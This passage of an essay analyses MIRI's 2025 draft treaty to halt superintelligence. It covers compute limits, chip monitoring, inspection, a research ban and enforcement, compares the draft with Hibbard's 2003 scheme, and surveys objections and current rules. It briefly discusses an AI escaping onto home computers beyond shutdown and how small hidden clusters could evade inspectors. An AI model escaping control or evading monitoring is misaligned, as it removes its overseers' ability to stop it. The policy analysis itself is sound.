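| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run at the site, and developers may use only listed methods |
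| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23, in further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The upper limit is slightly below the scale of some strong models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so it is milder than the *TIME* article, in which Yudkowsky called for shutting down every large cluster.

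The unit for counting hardware is the H100, the Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Normally, only countries in the agreement could buy them.

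Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an unmonitored training run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^24 today, because 3^4.2 is about 100. If research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

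Each country would set its own penalties for illegal research, severe enough to deter it. One suggestion, made in a footnote, is that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. A country that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware, or sanctions. If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, but could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

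The halt might last for decades. Governments could consider lifting it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that the methods would work for ASI, and strong controls on misuse were in place. An internationally monitored project could then proceed.

### Hibbard's scheme and MIRI's compared

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. MIRI's draft has much in common with the enforcement plan Hibbard proposed in reply, but the two have different goals.

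| | Hibbard's scheme (2003) | MIRI's draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Machines that learn and exceed 10^15 operations a second | Training runs of more than 10^24 operations in total |
| Design rule | Human happiness must be the only initial reward | Larger permitted runs may use only listed methods |
| Who may exceed the limit | A government project, exempted users or, in the milder version, licensed companies | Nobody, apart from specific exceptions |
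| Hardware free from control | Single chips below 10^11 or 10^12 operations a second | Clusters of up to about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second |
| Detection | Circuits in chips, inspectors and informers | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| Publishing research | No restriction | No publication of forbidden research |
| Countries outside | Treaties and new international bodies | Export bans, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
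| When it ends | When safe superintelligence exists | When governments agree that development can proceed safely |

The greatest difference is that MIRI's limit on training, unlike Hibbard's law, does not specify what developers must build, so nobody has to know how to make a superintelligence safe. An inspector can also estimate the number of operations used in training without judging an AI's character, which largely answers Yudkowsky's old complaint that no court could check compliance with a good AI law.

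The complaint still applies to the research ban. Officials would have to decide whether a new method for analysing medical images, for example, could also make general AI cheaper to train. MIRI would let the technical body draw the boundary, as American officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret. The draft also avoids a dispute over what ASI is by presuming that anyone who trains a model illegally is trying to build it. This would make prosecution easier, but it would attribute the same intent to a careless hospital as to a company seeking superintelligence.

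MIRI's draft would let a private person own 16 times as much computing power as Hibbard would have allowed without a licence or exemption (see the table), even though MIRI is much more worried about AI. Hibbard used estimates of the brain's computing power to guess how fast a dangerous machine would have to be, whereas MIRI looked at which existing models had proved harmless.

Both plans rely on informers, but MIRI would also offer them legal protection and asylum abroad, which might help people in countries where the police work for the violators.

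### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would benefit from the growth of AI projects and from a chip industry that has become even more concentrated since 2003. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can make most AI chips with the usual manufacturing process, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

They think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days and one of 100 in about four months.

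Breaking the limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since developers had already trained larger models without disaster. The thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the biggest runs of 2025, so inspectors would have some time if the research ban held. If algorithms instead kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the same chips could train a model of equal ability in about four months, and after three years in about six weeks.

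A few months earlier, MIRI had reviewed the necessary tools in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which graded each by how ready it was. Officials could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and protect whistleblowers. Hardware that reports a chip's location, and methods for monitoring consumer computers, did not yet have working prototypes. Hibbard's self-policing chips mostly belong to the group without prototypes, so MIRI's draft would begin with inspectors in data centres.

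Barnett and colleagues also described a simpler plan, to stop making AI chips worldwide. Rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that the factories were idle, and one powerful state might even impose the halt alone. Barnett's group expected the world's AI computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2030, so an earlier halt would prevent more of that growth. MIRI's later draft keeps the existing chips and lets the factories run because of their benefits. A country that left that agreement could therefore resume training quickly, whereas a country that had stopped making chips might need a decade to rebuild the whole industry.

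Models that already exist are harder to control, because the limits govern training and a finished model can do harm whenever somebody runs it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the AIs of the time would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. By 2026 Yudkowsky was describing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a potential danger on the scale of a state, because it could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. Barnett and colleagues were not sure that anybody could shut down an AI that had escaped onto home computers, even by cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

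### Who would restrain the enforcers

MIRI concedes that governments could misuse a system that gathers AI chips in a few places, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is an effective reply to people who think alignment will be easy, but it adds little for those who share MIRI's view, since they expect a superintelligence to obey nobody.

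Yudkowsky compares the burden on ordinary people to that of nuclear controls. Nobody has to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life, and few people want to spend billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. This comparison understates the reach of MIRI's draft, which would cover clusters that cost half a million dollars. Officials could also interview people who had once worked on forbidden subjects and monitor where they work. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, who would lose some freedom to publish and to choose their work. The scheme is much narrower than the universal surveillance Bostrom had considered, but it would still impose a significant burden.

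The powers of the two leading countries are more worrying. They could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members. The whole Executive Council must consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, so either government could block one on its own territory. The council would review each military strike afterwards, but its decisions also require consensus, and the draft does not stop the attacker from voting. The draft requires any strike to be necessary and proportionate, but it also treats illegal training as an attempt to build ASI, which might give a government an excuse to bomb a rival's computers.

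MIRI would give Washington and Beijing these powers because it thinks no agreement could work without them. Their rivalry may be the best protection, since each would run its own investigations and try to expose the other's cheating. Caplan's fear of a world with no independent rivals would then apply only partly. If the two governments cooperated against everyone else, smaller countries would have little recourse.

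### Flight to other countries

The oldest objection to a ban is that the work will go elsewhere. MIRI accepts this for partial bans. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without restraining other countries, another competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly every state to join once those two agree, because of their political influence and lead in AI. Access to AI infrastructure would give states another reason to join.

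The nuclear precedent only partly supports this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. MIRI acknowledges these cases and says that even one country building ASI would be comparable to a full nuclear war. By that standard, an ASI treaty would have to be more effective than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been.

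Software poses an even greater difficulty. A state might hide a few researchers working on a kind of AI that needs little computing power. Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects would be harder to detect, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project and abandoning the agreement to build ASI themselves. But hidden research would probably go more slowly, so the ban could still delay ASI by years even if it eventually failed.

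### Lost benefits and rival remedies

Several people who answered Joy a generation ago have opposed the new proposals. Ray Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter. He called its standard, "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague to be practical, and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He also did not want to hold back work on medicine, education and renewable energy. Max More wrote the essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" that year.

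Goertzel, who had once proposed a machine to delay the Singularity, also refused to sign. He thought that language models like GPT-4 would never become AGIs, and that their misuse for disinformation did not justify a pause. In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that an AGI's values would depend on how people built and used it, and he favoured open, decentralised development. A ban would suppress such development, because it has to concentrate computing where inspectors can see it.

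MIRI would exempt narrow AI for purposes such as drug discovery, which partly answers Kurzweil's objection. Patients would still lose whatever treatments a more general AI might have found. How much they would lose is as uncertain as the danger, and if the book is right, they would not live to receive the treatments.

The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how likely disaster is, and is much easier to make at 90 per cent than at 10. The book's title presents disaster as certain, while MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many experts give, would justify their agreement. But a ban has risks of its own. If a failed attempt raised the danger from 10 to 15 per cent, a ban would need more than a one-in-three chance of success to reduce the overall risk. If enforcement brought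 a 10 per cent chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent tyranny, even a ban certain to stop ASI would not be worth having.

Someone could also accept the danger but prefer another remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully for two other claims they need: that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states instead deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Their plan would not need a treaty, but each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. MIRI has a more persuasive reason for haste, which is that chips will spread and algorithms will improve while governments wait.

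### Voluntary promises and binding laws

The six-month pause never happened. In October 2025, a new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures, which shows that the idea has spread well beyond MIRI. The statement was not binding and did not specify how to enforce a prohibition.

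Some heads of AI companies now say publicly that development should slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a title similar to that of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but either company could legally reverse its decision.

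Later that month President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The binding rules are narrower than a ban, and a company that complies with all of them may still train a larger model than any before it. The European Commission can fine developers who break the AI Act's rules for the largest models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. American export controls, which carry criminal penalties, come closest to the hardware rules in MIRI's draft, but they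 are meant to slow China while American companies continue.
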